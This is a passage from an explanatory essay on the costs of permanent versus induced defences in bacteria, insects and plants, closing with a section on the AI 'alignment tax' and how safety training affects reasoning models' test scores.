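- Growth of CRISPR-immune bacteria = r × e^(−τaV)

Here r is the growth rate of an unprotected, uninfected bacterium and c is the permanent cost of the surface mutation. V is the number of viruses, a is how readily each one infects a cell, and τ is the harm done by each infection. It follows that CRISPR-immune bacteria grow faster as long as

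V < c / (τa)

With invented values of c = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, and time in hours, a bacterium does better with CRISPR than with the surface mutation unless viruses infect it more than once every two hours. The less the surface mutation harms the bacterium, the fewer viruses are needed to make it the better defence.

PA14's version of CRISPR is an odd example of an induced defence, though. Once a cell has the right spacer, its CRISPR proteins are already present and do not increase when a virus arrives. This makes it similar to the stored toxin ingredients of cabbages, which count as a constitutive defence. The PA14 experiments are therefore a good test of whether frequent attack favours a fixed cost over one that rises with each infection, but a weaker test of whether it favours leaving a defence switched on.

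### The first days of an epidemic

A surface mutation is a copying error that can happen with or without viruses present, whereas a bacterium gains a CRISPR spacer only when a virus infects it. More viruses therefore produce CRISPR-immune bacteria faster, but also slow the growth of those bacteria more.

Watson and colleagues saw both effects in their 2023 experiments. One day after they added viruses, 9% of the bacteria had CRISPR immunity at a dose of 10 particles per millilitre, 59% at 1,000 and 70% at 100,000. By the third day, surface mutants were about as common as CRISPR-immune bacteria in the cultures with the greatest exposure, while CRISPR dominated where exposure was lower. A researcher who sampled only on the first day could have concluded that frequent attack favours CRISPR.

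Low nutrients had a similar delayed effect. In the two media with the least glucose, no bacteria had CRISPR immunity after a day, compared with 59% in the richest medium. This need not contradict the earlier finding that poor media favour CRISPR, because the bacteria in those two media were sparse and the virus, with few cells to infect, spread slowly. By the third day, CRISPR was appearing at much lower densities of bacteria and viruses than before.

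To test the role of mutation, the researchers started cultures with different numbers of bacteria and the same dose of virus. All the cultures grew to a similar final size, so the smallest doubled about 13 times and the largest about three times. After a day, 77% of the bacteria in the cultures that started smallest were surface mutants, while 51% of those in the cultures that started largest had CRISPR immunity. The number of cell divisions changed which defence evolved, even though the cultures ended with similar numbers of viruses.

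Whichever defence spreads first tends to remain the more common one. Each gives almost complete protection, so a bacterium that already has one gains almost nothing from the other. As resistance spreads, the virus also becomes rarer, so there is less pressure to evolve any other defence.

In *CRISPR-Cas in Pseudomonas aeruginosa provides transient population-level immunity against high phage exposures* (2024), Watson, Capria and colleagues followed such populations for longer. After a starting dose of 1,000 virus particles, about 93% of the bacteria had CRISPR immunity on day five, and the mixture stayed fairly stable until the experiment ended on day 12. After a dose of ten million, 55% had CRISPR immunity on day two and 39% were surface mutants, which then took over. The virus peaked at roughly similar levels in both treatments, though a day later after the smaller dose, and had died out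 in both by day six.

These results fit the prediction, but the researchers did not detect the cost that is supposed to explain them. Without viruses, surface mutants grew as well as CRISPR-immune and unprotected bacteria, although earlier experiments had found a cost. Watson and colleagues suggest that bacteria have little use for pili in a shaken flask, and that losing them would harm them more in nature. The researchers also tested only mutants that had lasted at least four days, which may have excluded the weakest ones.

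If c really is zero, the threshold in the model is also zero, and CRISPR-immune bacteria never grow faster than surface mutants. They could still become common by spreading first and driving the virus extinct before surface mutants caught up. CRISPR's success at low doses would then be due to timing rather than to avoiding the cost of a permanent defence.

The change to surface mutants under frequent attack benefited individual bacteria but left the population less protected, an effect that models of a single host would miss. CRISPR-immune bacteria destroy the viruses that enter them, which protects susceptible neighbours, whereas surface mutants leave the viruses intact. In a longer experiment that began with the high dose, the researchers added more virus on day five, and the bacteria wiped it out in all six populations. When the researchers added more on day ten, only about a quarter of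 the bacteria still had CRISPR immunity, and the virus persisted in every population until the experiment ended on day 30.

### Viruses that are hard to escape by mutation

DMS3vir is an atypical virus because researchers altered it so that it cannot lie dormant in a cell, and because PA14 already has a spacer that partly matches it, which makes new spacers much easier to gain. In *Resistance mutation supply modulates the benefit of CRISPR immunity against virulent phages*, Wright, Lovell and colleagues (2026) tested PA14 against 26 viruses, singly and in every possible pair. They compared ordinary bacteria with bacteria whose CRISPR system they had disabled, and repeated each of the 351 treatments 24 times.

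CRISPR helped against some viruses, made no difference against others and was sometimes a slight disadvantage. It helped most against a virus that matched a spacer PA14 already had. Against other viruses, it was most useful where bacteria rarely escaped by mutating their surface. For example, one group of closely related viruses seems to attach to the inner part of a surface molecule, where few mutations give resistance. CRISPR occasionally let bacteria survive these viruses. Related viruses attach to the outer part of the same molecule, where resistance mutations are more common, and CRISPR did not change how often bacteria escaped them. None of the bacteria gained new spacers during the experiment, so it is unclear how CRISPR helped against viruses that matched none of their existing spacers.

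Most models of defence assume that either permanent or induced protection can evolve, each with a given fitness cost. But real populations can evolve only the defences that their mutations produce. If a virus attacks constantly but almost no mutations give permanent protection by keeping it out, an induced defence may be the only one available, regardless of the level of exposure at which permanent protection would otherwise be favoured.

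This might help explain a pattern that seems to contradict the prediction. Wright and colleagues note that CRISPR is more common in natural microbial communities where viruses are more abundant. They suggest that CRISPR may be especially useful where there are many kinds of virus, because a bacterium is then more likely to meet one that it cannot easily escape by mutation. The pattern could also fit the simple cost comparison if some of the increase in CRISPR is a move from no defence to an induced one.

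### Fruit flies attacked in every generation

Animals offer a more direct test, because they can evolve to keep a response permanently on that their ancestors switched on only when infected. In *Constitutive activation of cellular immunity underlies the evolution of resistance to infection*, Leitão and colleagues set up six populations of about 200 fruit flies, all descended from 377 wild females. In three of them, parasitic wasps attacked the larvae in every generation, and only flies that had killed the wasp's egg went on to breed. The other three had no contact with wasps. After 33 generations, 76% of flies from the attacked populations survived an infection, compared with 10% of the others.

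A larva smothers a wasp egg with blood cells, including large, flat ones called lamellocytes, which it normally makes after an attack. About half the larvae from the attacked populations also wrapped up a harmless droplet of oil, which larvae from the other populations rarely did. Their immune response had become more reactive in general, not just better at withstanding the wasp's venom.

The researchers then measured gene activity in the larvae's blood cells. In 173 genes, activity had changed by at least half, either after an infection or through evolution under attack, and the two changes always went in the same direction. Uninfected larvae from the attacked populations had partly switched on the response that their ancestors made only when infected. After an infection, gene activity was similar in both sets of populations, so evolution had moved part of the response earlier without making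 it larger overall.

Zhou, Arunkumar and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of constitutively active humoral immune defenses in Drosophila populations*, continued the same populations to about the 60th generation and examined the fat body, which produces many antimicrobial peptides. Here too, genes that normally respond to wasps were partly active before any attack. But infection then raised their activity further than it did in flies that had evolved without wasps, and the difference was already clear two hours after the attack.

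| Part of the response | Before infection, in populations evolved under attack | After infection |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells in circulation | Permanently more numerous | Increase sooner |
| Immature lamellocytes | Permanently 3 to 5 times as common | Similar to flies evolved without wasps |
| Mature, flattened lamellocytes | Little change | Still made mostly in response to attack |
| Defence genes in the fat body | Partly active | More active than in flies evolved without wasps |
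| JAK/STAT, a signalling pathway that helps larvae make lamellocytes | Inactive | Switches on only in the populations evolved under attack |

The flies had evolved to carry out the early, slow steps all the time and the last step only when a wasp attacked. Twelve hours after infection, larvae from the attacked populations had eight times as many lamellocytes as the other larvae. Speed is especially important because the wasp injects venom that stops lamellocytes from forming, so a larva that starts late may lose the ability to respond.

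The permanent defence may also help to trigger the induced one. Immature lamellocytes make a signalling molecule that can activate the JAK/STAT pathway in other tissues. Zhou and colleagues suggest that having these cells ready allows a larva to send the signal before the venom blocks it. If so, the two defences work together, and frequent attack need not favour one over the other. The increase in both also fits Boots and Best's prediction that deadly parasites favour more of each.

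The experiment shows clearly that constant attack can make an induced response partly permanent. It provides less information about the level of exposure at which this happens, because the populations met wasps either in every generation or never, and most wild flies presumably live somewhere in between. The researchers also did not measure what the change cost the flies, although flies bred for resistance in earlier experiments competed poorly for scarce food. Two genes that help blood cells take up and use sugar had become more active in uninfected larvae, a possible sign that part of the energy cost of fighting a wasp had become permanent. One population kept its resistance through five generations without wasps, which confirms that the change was genetic, though five generations may be too few for a moderate cost to show.

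Other wasps may not have the same effect. In an earlier experiment with *Asobara tabida*, the genes that changed as flies evolved resistance did not significantly overlap with those that responded to infection. But the researchers analysed whole larvae, so they could have missed changes confined to blood cells.

### Beetles that evolved resistance or memory

An animal can also keep its defences low until a first, mild infection and then respond better to the next one. Biologists call this priming, or immune memory. Theory predicts that priming evolves when a parasite is very deadly or when animals meet it fairly rarely. In *Experimental evolution of insect immune memory versus pathogen resistance*, Khan, Prakash and Agashe (2017) infected populations of red flour beetles with *Bacillus thuringiensis* for 11 generations.

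Beetle populations injected with dead bacteria and then live ones evolved strong resistance that needed no earlier exposure and worked against several strains. Populations given only a high dose of live bacteria evolved priming, which protected them less well and only against a particular strain. In the ancestral beetles, priming had worked only against a low dose.

The populations that met bacteria twice in a generation were thus the ones that evolved permanent protection, which loosely fits the prediction about frequent attack. Surprisingly, priming did not evolve there, even though the dead bacteria gave those beetles a reliable warning in every generation. Priming evolved instead in beetles that received no harmless first dose, so it may have been a by-product of some other change that helped them survive. One population evolved priming first and resistance later, which suggests that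 a population's defence after a few generations of attack may not be its final one.

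## How plants place, time and economise their defences

Most plants can lose a leaf and grow another, but losing a flower stalk just before it sets seed may cost them most of their offspring. Optimal defence theory, which the ecologists Doyle McKey and David Rhoades developed in the 1970s, uses such differences to predict where a plant's defences should be strongest. They should be concentrated in tissues that matter most to the plant's fitness, that herbivores are most likely to attack and that are cheap to protect. A defence is worth having in a particular tissue if

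risk of attack × value of the tissue × share of damage prevented > cost of the defence

Suppose that a plant produces 20 fewer seeds if it loses a leaf and 400 fewer if it loses a flower stalk. Both face a 10% risk of attack, and a toxin would halve the damage. The plant gains from protecting the leaf only if making the toxin reduces its output by less than one seed, but it gains from protecting the flower stalk as long as the reduction is less than 20 seeds.

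According to *Testing the optimal defense hypothesis in nature*, the broadest form of optimal defence theory holds that plants will distribute their defences in any way that is adaptive. No observation could contradict that claim. Researchers can test the theory only by measuring value, risk and cost separately, and few have measured all three.

The theory also predicts that tissues herbivores attack often should have permanent defences, while those they rarely attack should rely on induced ones. This agrees with the general models that Tiffin (2006) summarises.

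### Parsnips, carrots and young leaves

Zangerl and Rutledge (1996) tested both predictions in wild parsnip, which makes the toxin xanthotoxin. They artificially damaged roots, leaves and reproductive parts and measured the toxin. They also surveyed three wild populations over two summers to find how often herbivores damaged each part.

| Part of the plant | Xanthotoxin before damage | Response to damage | Attacks in the wild |
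|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive parts | Highest | No increase | Frequent, with the most extensive damage |
| Leaves | Intermediate | Intermediate increase | Equally frequent, but less extensive |
| Roots | Lowest | Large increase | Least frequent |

The pattern fits the theory, and the toxin's effect on herbivores is unlikely to have produced it, since the parts with the most toxin were also the most heavily damaged. But three organs provide only three data points. Herbivores attacked leaves and reproductive parts equally often, so frequency of attack alone can't explain why reproductive parts had more toxin. Reproductive parts may be more valuable, or each attack may do them more harm. They may also have failed to respond to damage because they already contained as much toxin as they could make.

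*Exploring evolutionary theories of plant defence investment* tested several of these theories on "deadly carrot", a relative of the parsnip. The theories correctly predicted how the plant distributes its toxins above ground, but not the considerable share it keeps below ground.

McCall and Fordyce (2010) pooled published and unpublished studies of chemical defences in plants. Young leaves, which biologists generally assume to be more valuable than old ones, contained higher concentrations of defensive chemicals. The difference was just as large in studies of young leaves that had already expanded, which suggests that it isn't simply due to leaves making their toxins early and diluting them as they grow.

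However, McCall and Fordyce found no evidence that flowers were better defended than leaves, even though flowers are supposedly among a plant's most valuable parts. They suggest that flowers can't contain too much toxin because they have to attract pollinating insects. The parsnip seems to be an exception, perhaps because its toxins are most concentrated in buds and seeds, which don't need to attract pollinators. But if an unmeasured cost can always explain why a valuable tissue is poorly defended, the theory again becomes hard to refute.

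### Cheap defences first

Wan, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Plants respond to herbivory through sequential induction of cheaper defenses*, measured the cost of six defences in common ragweed. Three were small molecules, and the other three were bulkier: leaf hairs, tannins, and lignin, a tough material in cell walls. All six worked against at least one of three insect species. The researchers grew 1,200 plants from 12 populations and compared each plant's defences with its size. Plants with more hairs, tannins or lignin were smaller, but plants with more of the small molecules were not. Biomass fell by nearly half as hair density rose roughly ninefold.

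The researchers then put varying numbers of insects on ragweed plants, using 12 species in turn. The small molecules increased from the first bites onwards. Hairs, tannins and lignin didn't change until the insects had eaten between 29% and 53% of the leaf area, and increased steadily after that. The ragweed thus used its cheap defences against any damage and added the expensive ones only when the damage was severe. (An AI developer can do something similar, by running a cheap check on every request and an expensive one only on suspicious requests.)

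Factors other than cost might explain the order of the responses. One is build time, since hairs and lignin take longer to build than small molecules. Wan and colleagues reject this explanation because all the plants had the same time to respond, but a slow defence might still become measurable in that time only after heavier damage. The less costly defences also tended to work better than the more costly ones against one of the three insects, but not against the other two.

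The cost estimates are less certain than the order of the responses. They come from comparing plants that differed naturally, so some plants may have been both small and hairy for an unrelated reason. Wan and colleagues also measured growth rather than seeds, and only seven of the 12 populations individually showed the full pattern of costs.

Ragweed may also save resources by not using defences that would fail. Beetles never triggered an increase in rutin, one of the small molecules, and rutin didn't protect leaves against the one beetle species in the feeding tests. Grasshoppers and their relatives rarely triggered an increase in tannins, which didn't protect leaves against the grasshopper tested.

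### Wild tobacco with and without herbivores

Biologists had long assumed that induced defences help plants under attack and save them resources at other times, but nobody had shown either in wild populations. *Jasmonate-induced responses are costly but benefit plants under attack in native populations* (Baldwin, 1998) tested both ideas on a wild tobacco, *Nicotiana attenuata*, in the deserts of the western United States. The plant's seeds lie dormant until smoke from a wildfire makes them germinate. Few herbivores live on freshly burnt land, but they return over the next few years, so Baldwin could compare plants under light and heavy attack by choosing burns of different ages.

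When an animal chews the leaves of wild tobacco, the leaves produce jasmonic acid, a hormone that makes the roots produce more nicotine. Nicotine is poisonous to most herbivores, but it can tie up 6% of the plant's nitrogen. Baldwin matched 745 pairs of undamaged plants by size, then injected a form of the hormone into the soil around one plant in each pair and water around the other. This activated the defence without removing any leaf, which separated the cost of defence from the harm caused by a wound. Grasshoppers given a leaf from each plant in a pair ate ten times as much of the leaf from the water-treated plant.

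| Comparison | Output of treated plants relative to untreated ones |
|---|---|
| Plantation with fencing and insecticide | 26% fewer seeds |
| One-year-old burn with very little damage | 17% fewer seed capsules |
| Another one-year-old burn: neither plant attacked (43 pairs) | 20% fewer seeds |
| Same burn: both plants attacked (160 pairs) | 16–18% more capsules and seeds |
| Same burn: only the untreated plant attacked (25 pairs) | 58–60% more capsules and seeds |
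| Two-year-old burn with heavy damage | No significant difference among survivors |

In the second burn, "attacked" means the plant had lost at least a fifth of its leaf area by early July. Defending unnecessarily greatly reduced seed production. The loss from the hormone was about the same as when Baldwin pulled half the leaves off other young plants, which then produced 27% fewer seeds.

The pairs in which herbivores attacked both plants also show how a delayed defence affects seed production. The untreated plants could still switch on their defences after the first bites, so Baldwin was comparing a defence that was active before the attack with one that started after it. Plants with the earlier defence produced 16 to 18% more seed.

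These results suggest that a wild plant does better to defend itself in advance if the chance of attack is above about 60%. In the second burn, treated plants produced on average about 850 more seeds than their untreated partners when herbivores attacked the untreated plant, but 1,100 to 1,300 fewer when it escaped. The chance of attack in this burn was 77%, and treated plants did produce 8% more seed overall. The 60% figure is approximate because the calculation leaves out pairs in which either plant died before setting seed.

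Baldwin found no significant difference in seed number among the plants that survived heavy attack, but this may understate the benefit of treatment, because survival is also part of fitness. Ten days after the first treatment, a third of the untreated plants had lost more than 40% of their leaf area, compared with 1% of the treated ones. Of 300 pairs, 66 treated and 48 untreated plants survived to set seed. In 43 pairs only the treated plant survived, and in 25 only the untreated one. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. On the other two-year-old burn, no pair survived to set seed, so an early defence made no difference there.

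In *Benefits of jasmonate-dependent defenses against vertebrate herbivores in nature*, Machado, McClure and colleagues (2016) found that tobacco plants unable to make enough of the hormone jasmonate suffered more damage from both insects and vertebrates, but only the vertebrate damage significantly reduced their number of flowers. Mammals such as rabbits and squirrels ate more than three quarters of the leaf area that the plants lost. A test with caterpillars alone could therefore underestimate the defence's value in the wild.

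The hormone always raised nicotine and resistance rather than changing them at random, which Baldwin counts as evidence against Adler and Karban's "moving target" idea.

Jasmonic acid affects much more than nicotine, so the experiment can't show which response caused the costs and benefits. In *Fitness benefits of trypsin proteinase inhibitor expression in Nicotiana attenuata*, Zavala and Baldwin (2004) narrowed this down by altering the genes for a single defence, a group of proteins that interfere with insects' digestion. Without caterpillars, plants that made little or none of these proteins produced more seed capsules than plants that made a lot, but with caterpillars they produced fewer.

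A plant's neighbours also affect the cost of defence. Glawe and colleagues (2003) cite experiments in which activating the defences of wild tobacco reduced its fitness only when it competed with plants whose defences had not been activated. Presumably those neighbours grew faster and took more of the light and nutrients. A researcher who grew each plant in its own pot could miss the cost.

### Costs that come from other species

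A defence can also harm a plant by changing how other species affect it. *Plant Community Diversity Influences Allocation to Direct Chemical Defence in Plantago lanceolata* calls these harms ecological costs, to distinguish them from the resources the defence uses up. A plant may become less attractive to pollinators or helpful root fungi, or more vulnerable to a different enemy. *Tomato Reproductive Success Is Equally Affected by Herbivores* adds that defences can drive away the predators and parasites that kill herbivores.

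Nicotine may have a cost of this kind, because it may protect caterpillars that can tolerate it from their own enemies. Baldwin cites evidence that fewer of some such caterpillars may fall victim to parasites when they feed on tobacco with a lot of nicotine. Proteins that slow digestion can cause a similar problem. A caterpillar that grows slowly is exposed to predators for longer, but if there are no predators, it may eat more of the plant.

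Cases where defence against one enemy makes a plant more vulnerable to another are easier to document in crops. *The immune receptor XA21 causes semi-male sterility and grain loss in rice* (de Toledo Franceschi, Vergish and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of the barley gene *mlo* that gives strong, lasting protection against powdery mildew. It also makes barley more susceptible to other diseases and reduces the grain harvest by 5 to 15%. Hormones can cause the same kind of conflict. Jasmonic acid helps plants resist insects, but applying it to rice seedlings weakened their resistance to a bacterial disease.

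The evidence that defences deter pollinators is more indirect. McCall and Fordyce infer this cost from the fact that flowers are weakly defended, which could have other causes. Ecological costs are hard to generalise about because they depend on which species live nearby. Many disappear in a growth chamber that contains one kind of plant and one kind of insect, so laboratory experiments probably underestimate the total cost of defence.

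### The cost of a single resistance gene

Many plants have resistance genes, which typically encode a receptor that recognises a particular pathogen and triggers a strong immune response. The response is induced, but the receptor has to be present before the pathogen arrives. *Global expression patterns of R-genes in tomato and potato* found that the activity of these genes changed only modestly after infection. In a healthy plant, the cost of a resistance gene is therefore the cost of maintaining the receptor, plus that of any immune responses it triggers by mistake.

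The cost of resistance is hard to isolate because resistant and susceptible plants usually differ in many other genes. Burdon and Thrall (2003), in *The fitness costs to plants of resistance to pathogens*, explain how Tian and colleagues solved this problem that year in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, the standard laboratory plant and a small relative of mustard. Tian and colleagues inserted *RPM1*, a gene that gives resistance to the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae*, into susceptible plants. They placed the gene between two short DNA sequences that allowed them to cut it out of some of the descendants. This gave them four pairs of lines that differed only in whether they had the gene. In a field trial, plants with *RPM1* were smaller and produced 9% fewer seeds on average.

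A loss of 9% is surprisingly high for one gene, because a plant needs resistance genes against many pathogens. If ten genes each reduced seed production by 9%, and the losses multiplied, the plant would lose 61% of its seeds. Even at 3.5% per gene, the average Burdon and Thrall cite from an earlier review of resistance costs, it would lose 30%. Modern wheat varieties often have four to six genes against stem rust alone, though at most two of them still work. Burdon and Thrall conclude that either some resistance genes have no cost, or the costs don't simply add up or multiply.

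*RPM1* may reduce a plant's fitness more than most resistance genes do. Susceptible plants lack the entire gene, whereas susceptible and resistant versions of most other resistance genes differ by much smaller changes. The earlier review also found some sign of reduced fitness in only about half of 88 studies of resistance to herbivores, pathogens and herbicides.

Another *Arabidopsis* gene, *RPS5*, reduces seed production by about 10% when there is no disease. *Hybrid Incompatibility of the Plant Immune System* reports that when researchers infected the plants, those with *RPS5* were 9.6 to 32% fitter than those without it. Suppose the disease strikes the whole population in some generations and is absent in others. Based on these figures, the gene would be an advantage in the long run only if disease struck in at least a quarter to a half of generations. This is a rough estimate because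 the two measurements come from different conditions, but it suggests why resistant and susceptible plants might coexist for a very long time.

A gene with a more obvious cost has also persisted. Weigelworld's *Two papers on GWAS and fitness trade-off published in Nature* (2010) describes a version of the gene *ACD6* that slows the growth of *Arabidopsis* but protects it against a wide range of pathogens. About 20% of *Arabidopsis* plants worldwide have it. Factors other than cost could also explain such a mixture. Burdon and Thrall point to simulations of many separate plant populations in which resistant and susceptible plants coexisted even though resistance had no cost.

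### A false alarm in rice flowers

None of this explains why an idle receptor should be such a burden on a plant. Making one kind of protein should not take 9% of the plant's resources. The study of rice by de Toledo Franceschi and colleagues suggests that the receptor encoded by at least one gene is not idle.

The gene, *Xa21*, comes from an African wild rice and protects against bacterial blight. The researchers compared ordinary rice with two lines that had the gene, one of which made more of the receptor than the other. In a growth chamber at 24°C by day, with no blight bacteria, grains formed in 80% of the flowers on ordinary plants, 31% of those on the line with less of the receptor and 3% of those on the line with more. Otherwise the plants looked normal. In a Florida greenhouse in summer, where daytime temperatures ranged from 30 to 43°C, the gene made no significant difference to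 the number of grains.

In the cooler plants with the gene, much of the pollen was defective and many of the anthers, the sacs that hold the pollen, failed to open. The anthers also contained more reactive oxygen, which the same receptor produces in leaves when it detects the bacterium. The researchers therefore suspect that a substance in the rice flower activates the receptor, though they have not identified it. If they are right, most of this harm occurs because the receptor triggers a defence without the bacterium in a particularly sensitive part of the plant.

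The flowers also contained less jasmonic acid, a hormone that anthers need to open. Spraying the plants with a form of the hormone largely restored anther opening, so the problem was at least partly a shortage of this signal rather than a lack of energy or materials.

The temperature effect could explain why researchers missed the cost for so long. They have put *Xa21* into many rice varieties since 1995, and most reported no harm to the plants' development, presumably because they grew the plants in warmer conditions. Other resistance genes may also have costs that appear only in weather nobody has tested.

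### Lower costs through priming and tighter control

A plant can reduce these costs through priming, in which an early warning readies its defences without fully activating them. Kumaraswamy and Huang (2026), in *Plant resistance*, note that the warning can come from airborne chemicals as well as infections. Chemicals from potato plants under attack made neighbouring plants more resistant to a caterpillar. The effect varies considerably between genetic varieties of the same species.

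In *Costs and benefits of priming for defense in Arabidopsis* (2006), van Hulten and colleagues treated plants with BABA, a chemical that primes them at a low dose and directly activates their defences at a high dose. In healthy plants, the low dose slowed growth slightly and did not affect seed production, while the high dose strongly reduced both. Among infected plants, the primed ones were almost as resistant as those with fully active defences, and had higher fitness than either those plants or untreated ones.

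Priming makes induced defence a better alternative to permanent defence because it shortens the delay before protection begins. In the simple cost comparison, permanent defence became the better option when the risk of attack was above 9%. If priming raises the upkeep of the induced defence from 0.2 to 0.3 but reduces the harm during the delay from 15 to 5, that threshold rises to 17%. This advantage depends on the warning reliably predicting attack, since a primed plant has the extra upkeep even if no attack comes.

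Another way to lower the cost is to control when a plant makes a defence protein. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA, then translates it. In *uORF-mediated translation allows engineered plant disease resistance without fitness costs* (2017), Xu and colleagues put short sequences in front of a defence gene to largely block translation until the plant detects a pathogen. A healthy plant therefore makes little of the protein, but it already has the messenger RNA and can respond quickly to infection. Rice with an *Arabidopsis* immune gene under this control resisted several diseases, with no detectable loss of fitness in the laboratory or the field.

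Rice already has a control of this kind that depends on place rather than time. De Toledo Franceschi and colleagues describe an enzyme in rice flowers that cuts up the XA21 receptor. Without the enzyme, the receptor builds up and plants can become sterile even in warm conditions. Rice engineered to control *Xa21* with a maize DNA sequence has very high levels of the receptor in its leaves and strong resistance, yet produces normal amounts of grain. A plant can have a lot of this receptor with little apparent harm, as long as the receptor is not active in the wrong part of the flower.

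Breeders have also used a stretch of rice DNA called *Pigm* for more than 50 years without an overall loss of yield. One gene in it, *PigmR*, protects against many strains of rice blast, a fungal disease, but reduces grain weight by about 2%. A neighbouring gene, *PigmS*, more than makes up for this loss by increasing the number of grains by about 5%.

### Scarce resources or adjustable wiring

Researchers disagree about why defended plants grow less. The traditional explanation is that resources are scarce, and a plant can't use the same carbon or nitrogen for both a toxin and a new leaf. The alternative is that the hormones that activate defences also slow growth, even when a plant has enough resources for both. If so, breeders might be able to stop defences from slowing growth by changing a few genes.

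In *Arabidopsis*, a family of 13 proteins called JAZ normally restrains the plant's response to jasmonic acid. In *Rewiring of jasmonate and phytochrome B signalling uncouples plant growth-defense tradeoffs* (2016), Campos, Yoshida and colleagues disabled five of these proteins, which left the response partly switched on all the time. The resulting plants, called *jazQ*, were much more resistant to caterpillars but had smaller leaves and shorter roots.

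They then treated about 50,000 *jazQ* seeds with a chemical that causes random mutations, and searched the descendants for plants that had grown large again without losing a red pigment associated with the defence response. One of these plants had lost phytochrome B, a light sensor that detects shade from neighbouring plants. A plant without this sensor grows as if it were always in the shade, with long leaf stalks and flat, thin leaves. This mutation alone makes *Arabidopsis* highly susceptible to caterpillars, but plants that also had the *jazQ* mutations grew larger leaves than either parent line and were as well defended as *jazQ*.

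The result is difficult to explain if *jazQ* plants were small only because defence had used up their resources. The combined mutants grew well and remained strongly defended, although they did not photosynthesise more per square centimetre of leaf and the whole plant photosynthesised about as much as an ordinary one. Campos and colleagues conclude that the jasmonic acid pathway itself slows growth when it activates defence. Other evidence also suggests that the hormone affects growth directly. According to *Control of Carbon Assimilation and Partitioning by Jasmonate*, it slows root growth so predictably that laboratories use this effect to measure a plant's sensitivity to the hormone.

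But resources still limited the mutants to some extent. Their leaves were larger partly because they were thinner, so carbon had moved from one use to another. Campos and colleagues accept that scarce resources and hormone signalling can both contribute. The resource explanation also fits the wild tobacco well, since a nitrogen-rich toxin can leave less nitrogen for seeds, and a cost can appear only when plants compete with neighbours. The *Arabidopsis* plants grew in soil in controlled chambers, where the effects of a resource shortage may not have been very apparent.

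The two explanations also address different questions. The mutants show what slows growth in a plant today, but not why a hormone that activates defence evolved to slow growth as well. One possible reason is that plants which kept growing quickly under attack tended to run short of resources later, in a drought or after a second attack. In that case, slowing growth would be a precaution against scarcity, and removing this response would be harmless only where resources were reliable.

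Campos and colleagues also predict that their mutants might do worse than ordinary plants in nature, because the mutants have lost two of the main systems that adjust a plant to its surroundings. Genes that help the plant cope with other stresses were also less active in the mutants. A later review, *Jasmonate Signaling Pathway Modulates Plant Defense, Growth, and Their Trade-Offs*, reports that losing the light sensor also restored reproduction in *jazQ* plants. This makes the result more relevant to fitness, but seed production in a growth chamber doesn't show how the plants would do against competitors, varied enemies and bad weather, which Campos and colleagues left for future work.

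Other mutants can also resist disease without growing slowly. *Arabidopsis cell wall composition determines disease resistance specificity and fitness* examined 18 mutants with altered cell walls, many of them more resistant to disease. Nine had leaf rosettes 30 to 80% smaller than those of ordinary plants, and six produced significantly less seed. The rest had no such loss, but all the plants had ample water and nutrients, which might have hidden some disadvantages.

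Field results for crops are mixed. *Overexpression of Arabidopsis Nucleotide-Binding and Leucine-Rich Repeat Genes RPS2 and RPM1(D505V)* describes rice with either of two *Arabidopsis* resistance genes permanently switched on. Both kinds resisted disease better than ordinary rice, but in experimental fields they were shorter, had fewer stems and set less seed. The rice with *Pigm* and the rice that Xu and colleagues engineered both avoided an overall loss in the field. But farmers usually supply fertiliser and remove weeds, so a defence that does little harm to rice in a farmed field could still do considerable harm to a wild plant.

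## What safety measures cost AI developers and users

The EA Forum, a discussion site, defines the alignment tax, sometimes called the safety tax, as the extra cost of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what people want. The idea goes back at least to 2017, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the extra development time that alignment would need. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) treats the tax as the cost of insisting on aligned systems, and distinguishes ways to pay it from ways to reduce it.

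*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) tested models on coding problems with and without a prompt designed to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did noticeably better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used people's ratings to train GPT-3 to follow instructions better. The resulting model, InstructGPT, had only minimal losses on public language tests, and raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

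Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divided the cost into lost performance, development cost and delayed release. Researchers usually measure lost performance as a drop in test scores. Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, suggested measuring the extra computing needed to win the score back, which is easier to convert into money. If a safe model always has to write two answers and keep the better one to match an unsafe model, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on one task in ten, it uses 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the computing, a tax of 30%. (Leike wrote 40%, and a reader of Leike's post on the forum LessWrong corrected the sum.)

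### Lost reasoning ability

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. They used two sets of training data. In DirectRefusal, the model thinks briefly, using fixed wording, and then refuses. In SafeChain, it reasons at length before answering. They compared each model with itself before safety training. GPQA is a multiple-choice science test at PhD level.

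| Model | Safety data | GPQA score, before and after | Harmful answers to harmful questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 58.6 → 35.4 | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 58.6 → 51.5 | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-32B | DirectRefusal | 55.6 → 40.4 | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-32B | SafeChain | 55.6 → 54.6 | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | 49.5 → 34.9 | 29.5% → 1.2% |
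| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | 49.5 → 41.4 | 29.5% → 30.5% |

DirectRefusal cut s1.1-32B's average score across GPQA and two maths tests from 63.4 to 32.5, below the 40.8 of the ordinary model that s1.1-32B was built from. SafeChain appears to lower scores much less, but it also improved safety less, and LIMO-32B lost eight points without becoming any safer. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring the loss in performance at a fixed level of safety, which would avoid comparing defences that differ in strength.

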